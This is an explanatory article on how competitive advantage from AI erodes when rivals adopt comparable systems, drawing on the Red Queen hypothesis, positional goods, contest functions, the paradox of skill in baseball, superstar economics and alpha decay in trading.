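# Erosion of relative advantage when rivals adopt comparable AI systems

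## What does it mean to say that an advantage is relative?

Relative advantage is the gap in capability between a competitor and its rivals. Absolute capability is how well a person, a firm or an AI system performs a task, regardless of how well others perform it. A runner who cuts her marathon time from 3 hours to 2 hours 45 minutes has raised her absolute capability. Whether she has also gained a relative advantage depends on how much the other runners improved. If they all bought the same improved shoes, she may finish in the same place as last year.

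People often describe AI systems in absolute terms, saying that a new one writes better code than the last or reads medical scans more accurately. Many buyers also hope to get ahead of rivals, for example by attracting more customers than the firm across the street or getting a job for which two hundred others have applied. When everyone has the system, the code it writes is still better, but a firm that bought it may no longer have an advantage over its competitors.

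### Contested and uncontested domains

In some tasks, the benefit depends on absolute capability, regardless of how capable others are. A doctor who picks the right antibiotic cures the infection, and her patient recovers just as quickly if the hospital in the next town starts picking the right one too. A proof of a theorem holds no matter how many other mathematicians could have found it.

A contested domain is an activity in which one party's result depends on how well its rivals perform. Chess is the clearest example. The two players share one point, so a player who improves gains nothing against an opponent who has improved as much. Lawsuits, auctions and short-term trading come close to this. *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (2026) models investment firms that keep upgrading their AI for fear of falling behind, while their net gains add up to zero.

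Most activities produce both contested and uncontested gains. Suppose two firms have 500 customers each. One buys an AI sales model that helps it find 100 people who had never bought the product and win 150 customers from its rival. It now has 750 customers and the rival has 350. Then the rival buys an equally good model, finds another 100 new customers and wins back the 150, so each firm ends with 600. The new customers were an uncontested gain, which both firms keep. The 150 were a contested gain, which the first firm lost when its rival caught up. Anyone who measured the first firm's gain before then would have counted 250 extra customers, two and a half times the lasting gain of 100.

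A lawyer who drafts a clear will serves her client whatever other lawyers can do, but in court she has to outdo the other side. The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift gave legal representation and education as examples of goods whose worth depends on how much of them other people have (discussed in Tyssedal, 2025, *What is a positional good?*). Their least obvious example is health, which people value mainly for its own sake but which also gives healthier applicants an edge when competing for jobs.

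Even the antibiotic and the theorem have a contested side. Mathematicians race to be first with a proof, and bacteria evolve resistance.

### The Red Queen

The best-known image for contests in which everyone improves comes from biology. In 1973 the American evolutionary biologist Leigh Van Valen published "A New Evolutionary Law" in a journal he had founded, after several leading journals had rejected the paper (Solé, 2022, *Revisiting Leigh Van Valen's "A New Evolutionary Law" (1973)*). For many groups of organisms, Van Valen had plotted how many members survived to each age. On a logarithmic scale, the plots were roughly straight lines.

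A constant risk of extinction produces a straight line on a logarithmic plot of surviving species. If each species runs the same risk λ per million years, then N₀ species shrink to N₀e^(−λt) after t million years, and half of them are extinct after (ln 2)/λ million years. A species that has already lasted ten million years is then as likely to die out in the next million as one that has just appeared. This is puzzling if natural selection keeps improving species, because the older ones ought to be safer.

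Van Valen's explanation was that a species' environment consists largely of other species, which also improve. He named the idea after the Red Queen in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, who tells Alice that it takes "all the running you can do" to stay in the same place. Each species, he wrote, is to a good approximation playing a zero-sum game, in which any player's gain equals the others' loss. He added that "no species can ever win, and new adversaries grinningly replace the losers", in a 1973 passage reproduced in OxfordStrat's *Leigh Van Valen*.

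Van Valen later gave the idea a physical basis in *Evolution as a Zero-Sum Game for Energy* (1980), using the example of sunlight in a forest. Light used by one plant is unavailable to any other. A rise in one species' fitness, which he measured roughly by the energy it controls, therefore comes with an equal net fall across all the species it interacts with. Heylighen also uses the forest in *The Red Queen Principle* (1993). Each tree grows taller to reach the light, and its neighbours do the same, so on average every tree gathers as much sunlight as before while putting far more resources into its trunk. The added height is absolute progress, which the hypothesis never ruled out, as *The Original Red Queen's Hypothesis* (2010) points out.

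Researchers still dispute how far the hypothesis holds in nature. Solé cites research on fossil land mammals that strongly supports it over explanations based on the physical environment. Vermeij and Roopnarine (2013) argue for abandoning it in *Reining in the Red Queen*. In their simple game, three species push one another's traits up or down, and only 3 of the 64 possible arrangements kept all three evolving in a steady direction. The game gives every interaction the same strength, so this count is weak evidence about real ecosystems. Their other objection is more relevant to AI. Species that help one another can raise the productivity of the whole system, which leaves more to divide. Van Valen had conceded part of this by calling the zero-sum constraint an idealization and exempting the first occupation of new habitats, where a newcomer displaces nobody. The 100 new customers in the sales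 example are comparable to a new habitat.

The claim that carries over from biology is therefore conditional. Equal improvements cancel when the prize is fixed, but they need not cancel when improvement enlarges the prize. They can also do harm. In the economic model of *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), each firm expects to win market share by automating more than its rivals. When all of them automate, these gains cancel, and the firms lose consumer demand that they all depended on. Better AI makes the trap worse because it increases the market share each firm expects to gain.

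### Positional goods

The British economist Fred Hirsch came to a related idea by asking why economic growth disappointed people who were plainly getting richer. In *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, a chapter of his book *Social Limits to Growth*, Hirsch (1976) argued that no amount of growth can satisfy certain wants. He distinguished the material economy, which produces things whose output can keep rising with productivity, from the positional economy, which covers whatever is "scarce in some absolute or socially imposed sense" or gets worse as more people use it. His examples of positional goods include Old Master paintings, suburban land and leadership jobs.

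Hirsch never defined a positional good precisely, and later writers have used the term in several ways. Tyssedal reconstructs positional goods as scarce goods whose supply is fixed or nearly fixed, at least in the short or medium term and without a loss of quality. If three attractive jobs are open, the three best-qualified applicants get them. If every applicant then spends two more years at university, the ranking may not change, in which case the same three people get the same jobs. Hirsch described this as a lengthening obstacle course. He called such competition zero-sum, which Tyssedal accepts only as a rough description, since the supply of many positional goods can grow a little. Hirsch's deeper complaint was that the competition is wasteful, because the applicants as a group lose once the extra years of study are counted.

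*Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (2025) applies similar reasoning to AI. In its model, academics adopt AI to raise the visible output of their research assistants, who are competing for advancement. Each adoption makes all the other assistants look slightly worse, so the other academics adopt AI too, and the competition uses up the productivity gains.

Hirsch's scheme has two layers that are easy to confuse. The scarce thing is the job or the house, and who gets it depends on rank in something else, usually money or qualifications. AI is mostly a means of moving up that ranking, which complicates the division between contested and uncontested domains. A firm that uses AI to halve its own costs takes nothing from anyone by doing so, but it can spend the savings on outbidding its rivals for land or engineers. The division therefore works well for a single task but less well for a whole economy,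 where gains in one domain can fund competition in another.

### Parity, diffusion, flattening and compounding

Parity is the situation in which rivals have AI systems of about the same capability. It does not make the rivals themselves equal. Write *s* for what a competitor brings of its own (talent, data, money) and *a* for what its AI system adds. The gap between competitors A and B is then

(s_A − s_B) + (a_A − a_B).

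When rivals adopt comparable AI systems, the difference between their gains from AI falls to about zero, but any difference they had without AI remains. If A scores 60 without AI, B scores 50, and the system adds 20 points to either score, A leads by 30 points while only A has the system. Once B has it too, the lead returns to 10, although both score higher than they did without AI.

The sum assumes that the system adds the same amount for everyone, and it may not. A system that doubled each competitor's score would put A at 120 and B at 100, so the gap would be 20 points once both had AI, up from 10 before either did. A system that gave B 25 points and A only 15 would leave them level at 75. The formula also doesn't show how much a gap of 10 or 20 points affects who wins, which varies a great deal between contests.

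Diffusion is the spread of a technology from its first users to their rivals, which brings about parity. Flattening is a narrowing of the differences in results between competitors. Diffusion can cause flattening but, as the doubling case suggests, it does not always do so. Compounding occurs when a lead grows because it helps its holder advance faster. For instance, a developer whose model outsells the others can spend the extra revenue on computing power for its next model.

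### Why rivals can hold the same system

Hardly any rivals build their own AI, and if each had to, they could rarely reach parity. Most individuals use a free account or a monthly subscription. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) lists four tiers of its ChatGPT assistant for individuals, named Free, Go, Plus and Pro. By December 2026, ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying, according to a Bloomberg report that the Chinese site DoNews relayed in *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. Firms that want AI inside their own software usually pay a developer to let their programs send requests to its model. Others use an open-weight model, whose developer has published its trained parameters so that anyone with suitable hardware can run it. Agents, AI systems that carry out tasks such as sending emails or making purchases, reach users through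 the same channels. A competitor can generally get access to any of these the same day.

Price and timing still separate users. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse* that OpenAI launched its Dots agents in late September 2026, in the same round of announcements as a $500 monthly plan. Dots then required at least the $100 Pro plan. They reached the $20 plan on 2 December, and Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that OpenAI often releases features to its higher tiers first. Users who paid for early access had a head start of about nine weeks over $20 subscribers.

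AI developers can use a model before they sell it to customers. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which models competition between AI firms, includes a delay between when a firm has a capability internally and when others can observe it. Two customers may therefore be equal to each other but well behind the developer that supplies them.

### The dispute

Observers who agree on all of this still draw opposite conclusions about how much power greater intelligence will bring. One side argues that power over other people comes largely from contests in markets, courts, elections and wars, where the gap between rivals decides the result. Because rivals will soon have similar systems, the intelligence that AI adds should bring much less power than its absolute capability suggests. Some writers doubt on broader grounds that intelligence leads to control. In *AI will change the world, but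 won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman reject the picture of an AI that takes over by playing "3-dimensional chess", though they claim only that their view is more likely true than false.

Others agree that only the gap matters but deny that it must close. A small lead can grow if its holder turns it into money, computing power or faster research before rivals catch up. In the most ambitious version of this argument, the intelligence explosion, AI systems improve their own successors. A lead can also last without growing. The economic literature on research races, which *Cooperating against Catastrophe* surveys, includes models in which firms that fall behind become discouraged and others in which a follower leapfrogs the leader.

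The two sides disagree mainly about whether rivals will obtain comparable systems before the leader can convert its lead into something they cannot buy. The argument from relative returns requires that they do. The argument from compounding requires that the leader converts its lead first, and also that the lead can be reinvested. Many leads cannot be. For example, a chess player who wins one game with a better engine starts the next with the same pieces as everyone else.

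## How does a gap in skill become a gap in results?

A small gap between rivals can produce a small gap in results or a very large one. A chess player who is slightly better than her opponent wins slightly more than half of their games, but a bidder who offers slightly more than everyone else gets the painting and the others get nothing. Economists describe the link with a contest function, a formula that turns rivals' capabilities or efforts into each one's chance of winning or share of the prize.

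### Two contest functions

The most widely used contest function comes from the economist Gordon Tullock. He published it in 1980 in an essay on rent-seeking, which means pursuing gains such as monopoly rights through lobbying rather than production. If one side has skill x and the other has skill y, the first side's chance of winning is

p = x^r/(x^r + y^r).

Only the ratio of the two skills matters here, and the exponent r sets how much it counts. With skills of 10 and 5, the stronger side wins 10/15 of the time, or 67%, when r = 1, and 89% of the time when r = 3. When r = 0, each side wins half the time regardless of skill. As r grows without limit, the stronger side's chance of winning approaches 100%.

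Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, proposed an alternative in which only the difference between the two sides matters:

p = 1/(1 + exp(−k(x − y))).

The constant k does the same job as r. With k = 0.1, skills of 10 and 5 give the stronger side 62%.

The two forms differ most for very weak competitors. Under the ratio form, a side with 0 has no chance against a side with more than 0. Under the difference form with k = 0.1, a side with 0 still beats a side with 10 about 27% of the time. Hirshleifer, who drew his examples mostly from war, expected the ratio form to fit battles on uniform ground with full information, and the difference form to fit conflicts in which the weaker side has refuges, information is poor, and the winner tires. He thought the same distinction applied to lawsuits and political campaigns.

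In the difference form, an extra point of skill raises the chance of winning most when the sides are level. With k = 0.1, it adds about 2.5 percentage points for level sides but less than half a percentage point for a side that already leads by 30. Hirshleifer considered this realistic for armies, which gain enormously by going from slightly smaller than the enemy to slightly larger. If he was right, rivals with comparable AI systems have more reason than before to care about the small differences that remain.

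The choice between the forms also depends on how luck affects performance. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, in *Contest Functions*, show that the difference form can arise when luck adds to or subtracts from each side's performance, and the ratio form when luck multiplies it. A dice roll worth up to six points is additive luck, because it helps a weak player as much as a strong one. Catching the public mood is multiplicative luck for a film, because it helps a well-made, widely released film more.

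### When both sides get the same AI

Suppose the two competitors with skills of 10 and 5 both start using the same AI system. The effect on the gap in their results depends on how the system changes their skills and on which contest function applies.

| | Skills | Stronger side wins, ratio form (r = 1) | Stronger side wins, difference form (k = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10 and 5 | 67% | 62% |
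| AI adds 20 to each | 30 and 25 | 55% | 62% |
| AI triples each | 30 and 15 | 67% | 82% |
| AI replaces both with 40 | 40 and 40 | 50% | 50% |

As Jia and colleagues point out, multiplying both sides by the same number leaves the ratio form unchanged, and adding the same number to both leaves the difference form unchanged. Giving everyone the same AI can therefore preserve, shrink, increase or eliminate the stronger side's advantage. Only full replacement has the same effect under both forms.

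The table also depends on the scale of measurement. The difference form is the ratio form with exp(kx) in place of x^r, so a tool that adds 20 points on one scale multiplies skill by a fixed factor on the other. A claim that AI "adds the same amount for everyone" therefore means little unless the scale is specified. For example, if a writing assistant raises every applicant's essay by ten marks, we can't tell from that alone how it affects who gets the job.

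A tool that only adds to people's own work can also end up replacing it, because people change what they do once they have the tool. In *Performance Manipulation*, Qiu, Yu and Xu (2026) model contestants who divide their effort between creative work, at which abler people are more productive, and routine work, which AI makes more productive for everyone alike. While AI is weak, contestants still do creative work, and the abler ones score higher on average. Once AI is strong enough, they all do only routine work, and no one can tell from the results who is abler.

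The evidence comes from nearly 1,500 scripts that contestants submitted on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. More able contestants put in roughly 50% more creative effort than the others but about the same routine effort, and they scored roughly 4% higher. This supports the prediction for weak AI. The competitions predate the surge in generative AI that followed ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so they can't be used to test the prediction that strong AI makes everyone look alike.

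### Why rivals adopt anyway

A short calculation shows why competitors adopt a shared tool even though it may leave them all where they started.

Take a ratio contest with r = 1 between two firms for a prize worth V. The firms now choose how much effort, x and y, to put in. Each unit of effort costs the first firm c₁ and the second firm c₂. The first firm's expected profit is

V·x/(x + y) − c₁x.

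It raises its effort until one more unit brings in exactly what it costs, and so does its rival. That gives two conditions:

V·y/(x + y)² = c₁ and V·x/(x + y)² = c₂.

Dividing one by the other gives c₁x = c₂y. Both firms spend the same amount of money, but the one with cheaper effort gets more effort for it. The first firm's chance of winning is p = c₂/(c₁ + c₂). Multiplying its condition by x shows that it spends V·p(1 − p), which leaves a profit of

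Vp − Vp(1 − p) = Vp².

With equal costs, p is 1/2 and each firm makes V/4. If one firm buys an AI tool that halves its cost of effort, its chance of winning rises to 2/3 and its profit to 4V/9, while the rival's profit falls to V/9. If the rival buys the tool too, both return to a chance of 1/2 and a profit of V/4. Each then spends the same amount on effort as it did before either had the tool, but puts in twice as much effort.

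So far nobody is worse off than at the start, but a fee for the tool changes that. Suppose the prize is a contract worth $36,000, so that each firm makes $9,000 when neither has the tool. If only one firm has it, that firm makes $16,000 before the fee and its rival makes $4,000. A firm would therefore pay up to $7,000 to buy first, and up to $5,000 to catch up with a rival that already has the tool.

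At any fee below $5,000, each firm does better by buying, whatever the other does. Both therefore buy, and each ends up worse off by the full fee than if neither had bought. With a fee of $3,000, they make $6,000 each instead of $9,000. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Between $5,000 and $7,000, only one firm buys, because the second would gain less than the fee by following. Above $7,000, neither buys. In general, the two limits are 5V/36 and 7V/36.

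The seller of the tool can also choose between charging both firms up to $5,000 and auctioning exclusive use. Each firm would bid up to $12,000 for exclusive use, the difference between having the tool alone and facing a rival who has it alone. Exclusivity pays the seller better in this example, but only if no other developer offers the losing bidder a similar tool.

The pressure to adopt is much stronger in crowded contests. *The theory of contests* (Corchón) gives formulas for any number of competitors. If ten equal firms compete for the same $36,000, each has a 10% chance of winning and expects a profit of only $360, because together they spend 90% of the prize. The first firm to halve its costs with an AI tool wins 53% of the time and expects about $10,000, while the others drop to about $100 each. When all ten have the tool, each expects $360 again. A firm without it would then do best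 to stop competing and earn nothing, so the tool is worth a fee of up to $360. A fee of $350 would leave each of the ten with an expected profit of $10.

*Hope, Signals, and Silicon*, the model of academic hiring in which AI adoption uses up its own gains, finds a similar result, which takes the form of a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no one can do better by changing course alone. *Optimal Large-Contest Design* (2026) mentions a possible real case, a surge in applications for research funding that observers have linked to AI, which may make applying nearly effortless. Some of the extra work falls on the people who read the applications, whom the calculation above leaves out.

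Whether the doubled effort is a waste depends on what it produces. Corchón separates contests that create nothing of value, such as a fight over monopoly rights, from contests that create something of value, such as research prizes. A government concerned with general welfare would stop many contests of the first kind and might subsidise the second. If both firms in the example use their extra effort to design a better bridge, the public benefits even though neither firm gains on the other.

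Real competitors may also spend more than the formula predicts. *Rent dissipation in simple Tullock contests* (Dickson et al., 2022) cites experiments in which people competing for shares of a prize tended to put in more effort than theory implies.

In a difference contest, giving both sides the same tool can start a conflict where there was none. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, the prize is worth 100, k is 0.04 and a unit of effort costs 1. Even at parity, where effort has the most effect, another unit raises the chance of winning by only one percentage point, which is worth 1, the same as its cost. Both sides therefore do nothing and expect 50 each. If a tool halves one side's cost, that side puts in 44 units, wins 85% of the time and expects about 63 after costs. Its rival still does best by doing nothing, and expects 15. Once both sides have the lower cost, neither can safely do nothing,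 and each keeps less than 50 on average, even if the tool itself is free.

### The paradox of skill

The contest functions treat luck as fixed and model how far skill can overcome it. Another approach measures how much of the difference in results across a whole field of competitors comes from skill. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, the investment strategist Michael Mauboussin described what he calls the paradox of skill: where both skill and luck affect results, luck becomes more important as skill improves.

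FutureBlind's *How to separate luck and skill* expresses the underlying idea as an equation:

Var(result) = Var(skill) + Var(luck).

Var is variance, the square of the standard deviation, which measures how widely something is spread around its average. The equation holds when skill and luck are independent. Suppose the standard deviation is 5 points for luck and 10 for skill. The variance of results is then 25 + 100 = 125, and skill accounts for 100/125, or 80%. If training, recruitment or a shared tool reduces the standard deviation of skill to 3, the variance of results falls to 25 + 9 = 34, and skill's share drops to 26%.

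Luck is as strong as before, but it explains more of the differences in results because competitors now differ less in skill. If skill and luck both follow bell curves, the more skilled of two randomly chosen competitors gets the better result 85% of the time in the first case and 67% in the second.

The equation does not include the average level of skill, so even if everyone had become twice as good or half as good, the shares would depend only on the spread. The phrase "as skill improves" in Mauboussin's short definition is therefore a little misleading on its own. His explanation is more careful, because he adds that the improvement also brought competitors closer together.

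### The vanished .400 hitter

Mauboussin credits the idea to the evolutionary biologist Stephen Jay Gould, who used it to explain why .400 hitters disappeared from baseball. A batting average is the share of a hitter's official attempts that end in a hit, so a .400 hitter succeeds four times in ten. Ted Williams of the Boston Red Sox hit .406 in 1941, and nobody in the American or National League has reached .400 since. Josh Gibson hit .466 in 1943 in the Negro Leagues, whose records became part of the official statistics in 2024 (MLB, *Statistics of the Negro Leagues officially enter the Major League record*, 2024). Seasons of .400 or better were much more common before Williams. Miceli (2005), in *Minimum Quality Standards in Baseball*, counts 35 of them, 22 before 1901.

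Hitters and pitchers both improved, and rulemakers kept them in balance by changing the height of the pitching mound and the definition of the strike zone. The league batting average was .259 in 1876–1890 and .259 again in the 1980s, which contradicts the obvious explanation that hitters got worse or pitchers improved faster. But Andres's *Can Stephen Jay Gould's theory explain why there were no batting Triple Crowns ...?* reports that the spread of batting averages, measured by standard deviation, has fallen steadily since the early twentieth century.

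Gould gave two main reasons. Players approached the limits of human ability, which left the best with little room above a much improved average player. They also copied one another. CFA Institute's *Alpha and the .400 Hitter* (2020) quotes him: "When someone discovers a truly superior way, everyone else copies and variation diminishes." Miceli adds that better scouting and training kept weak players out of the league. In his model, a hitter's average depends on his ability relative to the league's, so a great hitter's average falls when the weakest players leave, even if his ability hasn't changed.

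A slightly narrower gap in skill can make extreme results much rarer. In baseball, luck alone gives a batting average a standard deviation of about .021 over a season of 500 at-bats. A hitter whose true level is .350 will therefore reach .400 about once in a hundred seasons. If better opposition lowers his true level to .330, he will reach .400 less than once in a thousand seasons.

A person with a lower peak result can therefore be more skilled. *Comparing baseball players across eras via novel Full House Modeling* (Yan, Burgos and colleagues, 2022) estimates players' talent from how far they stood out in their own season and how many people they had to outdo. By this measure, Tony Gwynn's 1997 season shows more batting talent than Ty Cobb's 1911 season, although Cobb's average was higher. The ranking depends on estimates of how many potential players each era had, and it assumes that the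 most talented of them reached the major leagues.

However, the paradox holds only when skill converges, and it does not always do so. According to Miceli, adding teams to a baseball league widens the spread of skill by bringing in weaker players, and steroids widen it by raising the peak performance of those who take them. Andres compares batting with pitching. The batting Triple Crown, which goes to a player who leads his league in three batting statistics in the same season, had nine winners in the 34 seasons before 1967 and only one afterwards. The pitching equivalent had seven winners in those 34 seasons and ten afterwards. Pitchers also had better training and a larger pool of recruits, yet their extreme seasons did not become rarer. Andres suspects that teammates have more influence on the pitching award, which would make it a poorer measure of individual skill.

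The same condition applies to AI. In the example with standard deviations of 10 and 5, a system that adds 20 points to everyone's skill leaves skill's share at 80%, but one that triples everyone's skill raises its standard deviation to 30 and its share to 97%, so luck matters less. The paradox of skill predicts flattening only for AI that brings competitors closer together in skill, as copying did in baseball. Mauboussin advises people in crowded fields to look for activities in which skill still differs widely.

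### Repetition

A small edge becomes decisive if the contest runs long enough, because luck tends to cancel out over many rounds while a difference in skill persists. If luck is independent between rounds, the standard deviation of average luck over n rounds is its single-round value divided by √n. In the example where skill has a standard deviation of 3 and luck one of 5, skill explains 26% of the variance after one round. After 25 rounds, the standard deviation of average luck has fallen to 1, and skill explains 90%. Mauboussin makes the same point about tennis, where a five-set match contains so many points that the better player is usually clear by the end.

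Chess ratings make it possible to put numbers on this. The Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, gives each player a rating and predicts the score from the difference in ratings. In its common form, a player who leads by d points has an expected score per game of

1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 1/2. This is Hirshleifer's difference form with k of about 0.0058. A lead of 50 points gives an expected score of 57%, which a spectator at a single game would hardly notice.

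If there are no draws, the stronger player wins each game with a probability of 57%. She then wins an 11-game match about 69% of the time. She wins a 100-game match about 90% of the time, ties it about 3% of the time and loses it about 6% of the time. Draws strengthen the effect if the expected score stays the same, because they reduce the role of luck. If half the games ended in draws, she would win about 98% of 100-game matches. These figures don't show how strong engines affected actual chess results, since engines also changed how people play.

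This gives the weaker side a reason to prefer short or unusual contests. Mauboussin advises favourites to simplify the game and underdogs to complicate it, as David did when he refused armour and used a sling against Goliath. A start-up that can't beat an established firm over a hundred ordinary sales pitches may still win one large contract with an unusual proposal. AI agents could weaken this defence where they let firms compete in many more rounds, for instance by submitting a thousand bids in the time it once took to write ten.

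The arithmetic assumes that luck in each round is independent of luck in the others. If one event helps or hurts a competitor in every round, as a recession hurts a builder in every bid that year, a hundred rounds provide much less evidence about skill than a hundred independent rounds would.

### Winner-take-all prizes and superstars

The way a prize is divided can also magnify a gap. If two players with a 57% and a 43% chance of winning split $100 in proportion to those chances, they get $57 and $43. If the winner takes everything, one gets $100 and the other gets nothing. Each player's average payout is the same under both rules, but when the winner takes everything, the actual payouts are much further apart than the players' chances.

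A winner-take-all prize also changes average earnings when it follows a long contest. Over 100 games with $1 for each win, the player with the 50-point lead expects to earn about $57. With a single $100 prize for winning the match, she expects about $91, plus a little for the chance of a tie. She expects more because a small edge in each game becomes a large edge over the whole match.

In experiments cited by Dickson and colleagues, competitors put in more effort when the winner took the whole prize than when they shared it. In the model of Qiu and colleagues, more unequal prizes lead contestants of every ability to put more effort into creative work, which partly offsets the pull towards routine work that anyone with AI can do. An organiser who wants to identify able contestants may therefore have a reason to make prizes more unequal as AI improves, which would widen gaps in pay while gaps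 in performance narrow.

The economist Sherwin Rosen's 1981 article "The Economics of Superstars" explains how large gaps in income can arise without a contest for a single prize. In his model, buyers don't treat quantity as a full substitute for quality, so a patient would not swap one excellent surgeon for two mediocre ones. Some sellers can also serve many more customers at little extra cost, as a singer can by making recordings but a surgeon cannot. The best seller then charges a higher price and serves a larger market, and the two advantages multiply.

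A simplified version shows how strong this can be. Suppose a seller of quality q charges each customer a price proportional to q, and the total cost of serving m customers is proportional to m^a, where a is greater than 1. The seller adds customers until serving one more would cost as much as that customer pays. Total revenue then grows in proportion to q^(a/(a − 1)). If a = 2, costs climb steeply as customers are added, and revenue grows with the square of quality, so a seller who is 10% better earns 21% more. If a = 1.1, each extra customer costs only slightly more to serve than the last, the exponent rises to 11, and a seller who is 10% better earns nearly three times as much.

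Rosen's mechanism requires buyers who can recognise quality and leaves out luck, so it probably overstates how closely fame follows talent. But it does show that a narrower gap in skill need not mean a narrower gap in income. Suppose AI cuts the best seller's lead in quality from 10% to 5%, but also lowers the cost of serving more customers so much that a falls from 2 to 1.1. The lead in revenue then grows from 21% to 71%.

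## What happens to trading profits when rivals use the same algorithms?

In the contests described so far, the prize stayed the same size no matter how many rivals competed for it. Trading profits are different because trading on an opportunity changes the price that made it profitable. When rivals obtain the same algorithm, they share the profit from each opportunity, and the total profit shrinks.

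### Alpha, arbitrage and the Sharpe ratio

Alpha is the part of an investor's return that exceeds the normal return for the same risk. A fund that earns 11% in a year when equally risky investments earn 8% has an alpha of three percentage points. Anyone can earn the market's average return by buying a little of everything. Since investors together own the whole market, their alphas add up to roughly zero before costs, and one investor can beat the market only if others fall short of it.

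Strictly, arbitrage means buying something in one place and immediately selling it for more in another, without risk. Traders also use the word for any trade that exploits a wrong price, even when the price may move further from its correct value before it recovers. Most of the strategies below are arbitrage in this looser sense.

To compare strategies, investors commonly use the Sharpe ratio:

(average return − return on a safe asset)/standard deviation of returns.

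A strategy that beats the safe asset by an average of 0.1% a day, with a daily standard deviation of 1%, has a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.1. Multiplying by the square root of 252, the approximate number of trading days in a year, gives an annual ratio of about 1.6. The US stock market has had an annual ratio of about 0.4 over the long run, so a ratio above 2 that lasts for years is exceptional.

### How trading removes a mispricing

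Suppose a share is about to open at $102 because most investors have only skimmed overnight news that makes it worth $104. A trader who has used an AI model to analyze the news properly wants to buy, but every 100,000 shares that informed traders buy add $1 to the opening price, which all buyers pay. If she buys 100,000 shares, she pays $103 for each and makes $1 on each, or $100,000 in total. If she bought 150,000, she would make only 50 cents on each, or $75,000 in total.

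If her rivals get the same model, so that there are n informed traders, each does best by buying 200,000/(n + 1) shares, given what the others buy. The remaining mispricing is $2/(n + 1), and each trader makes $400,000/(n + 1)².

| Informed traders | Opening price | Profit of each | Combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $103.00 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 2 | $103.33 | $44,444 | $88,889 |
| 10 | $103.82 | $3,306 | $33,058 |
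| 100 | $103.98 | $39 | $3,921 |

When a second trader starts using the same model, the first loses more than half of her profit. When a hundred traders have it, their combined profit is 4% of what one trader made alone. Most of the lost profit goes to the people who sold their shares that morning, who get $103.98 a share instead of $103. The price is also more accurate, which helps anyone who relies on it, such as a company deciding whether to raise money by issuing shares.

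If similar news arrives every week, traders who learned to read it last week will be ready next time. As they put more money into trading on the same signal, it earns less, which is called alpha decay.

### Why profits do not fall to zero

Nobody would pay for the model if it earned only the profit in the last row of the table. Suppose each trader has to spend $1,000 on data and computing to interpret the news. Nineteen traders can cover that cost, but a twentieth would lose money. With nineteen traders, the price stops ten cents short of the true value, and each trader makes $1,000 before costs and nothing after. If the cost falls to $100, 62 traders can cover it, and the gap shrinks to about three cents.

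Grossman and Stiglitz made this argument general in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980). If prices already reflected all information, nobody could recover the cost of gathering it, so nobody would gather it and prices could not reflect it. A market with costly information must therefore settle at what they called an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium", where prices are just inaccurate enough for informed traders to recover what they spend on information.

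In Grossman and Stiglitz's 1980 model, a risky asset returns θ + ε. Any trader can learn θ by paying a cost c, but nobody can learn ε in advance. Traders who don't pay can guess from a high price that θ is high, but they can't be sure, because random changes in the asset's supply also move the price. As more traders pay, their advantage over the uninformed shrinks for two reasons. The price reveals more of what they know, and each of them has fewer uninformed people to trade with. Traders switch between paying and not paying until both groups expect to be equally well off after costs.

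The share of the information in θ that remains hidden from someone who sees only the price is then

(e^(2ac) − 1)/n,

where a measures how much traders dislike risk and n is the variance of θ divided by the variance of ε. With ac = 0.05 and n = 1, about 10.5% stays hidden. Halving the cost of information reduces this to 5.1%. Raising n, the quality of the information, reduces it too. The amount of random noise doesn't appear in the formula at all. More noise makes the price harder to read, but it also leads more traders to pay for information, until the price is as informative as before.

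A cheap language model that can read company news lowers c, the cost of information. The theory predicts that mispricings will then shrink but not vanish. The remaining profits only repay the cost of the information, and since all traders in the theoretical model face the same cost, none of them makes a net gain. To do so, a trader would need to get the information more cheaply than her rivals do, or to know something that they can't buy.

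Grossman and Stiglitz also expected trading to nearly stop when almost everyone is informed. In their model, people trade because they disagree, and they disagree little when they have the same information.

### What publication did to 97 signals

Long before language models, rival investors could learn the same methods from academic journals. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016), McLean and Pontiff used published research to measure alpha decay. They took 97 variables that earlier researchers had found to predict which stocks would outperform others. For each variable, they compared returns in the original sample with returns after the sample ended and after publication.

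Returns were 26% lower outside the original sample and 58% lower after publication. A strategy that had earned 1% a month would have earned 0.74% and then 0.42%. Part of the decline has nothing to do with competition, because researchers tend to publish the patterns that look strongest, and some of those look strong by luck. McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% as the most that luck could explain, and attribute the other 32 percentage points to investors who learned of the strategy from the publication.

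Publication is a plausible cause of the decline in returns that follows it, but some of that decline might have happened anyway, for instance because trading became cheaper or because investors found the same patterns on their own. Signals found by blindly searching through data, with no published paper behind them, also lose about half of their returns once the original sample ends.

More than 40% of the original return survived publication. The surviving returns were higher for portfolios concentrated in stocks that are hard to trade in large amounts, or whose prices swing for company-specific reasons, which makes them risky to bet on. This fits the theory of costly information, since profits last longest where they are expensive to collect. Returns fell most for the strategies that had originally earned the most, as one would expect if traders went after the best opportunities first.

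### GPT-4 reads the headlines

*Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (Lopez-Lira and Tang, 2023, revised October 2025) provides the best-documented case involving a language model. Lopez-Lira and Tang collected 159,137 observations of headlines about 4,123 US companies from October 2021 to May 2024. For each headline, they asked GPT-4 whether the news was good, bad or uncertain for the company's share price in the short term. They then simulated a portfolio that bought the stocks with good news and sold short those with bad news, which means selling borrowed shares to profit if the price falls. The version of GPT-4 they used had no training data from after September 2021, so the price movements it was asked to predict could not have been in its training data.

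On 93% of days, GPT-4's answers about overnight news matched the direction prices had moved by the market's opening. Nobody could trade on that move because it had already happened, but prices kept drifting the same way for a day or two. A simulated trader who bought or sold at the opening and reversed the trade at the close made an average of 0.34% a day before costs, with an annual Sharpe ratio of 2.97. About three quarters of that return came from bad news.

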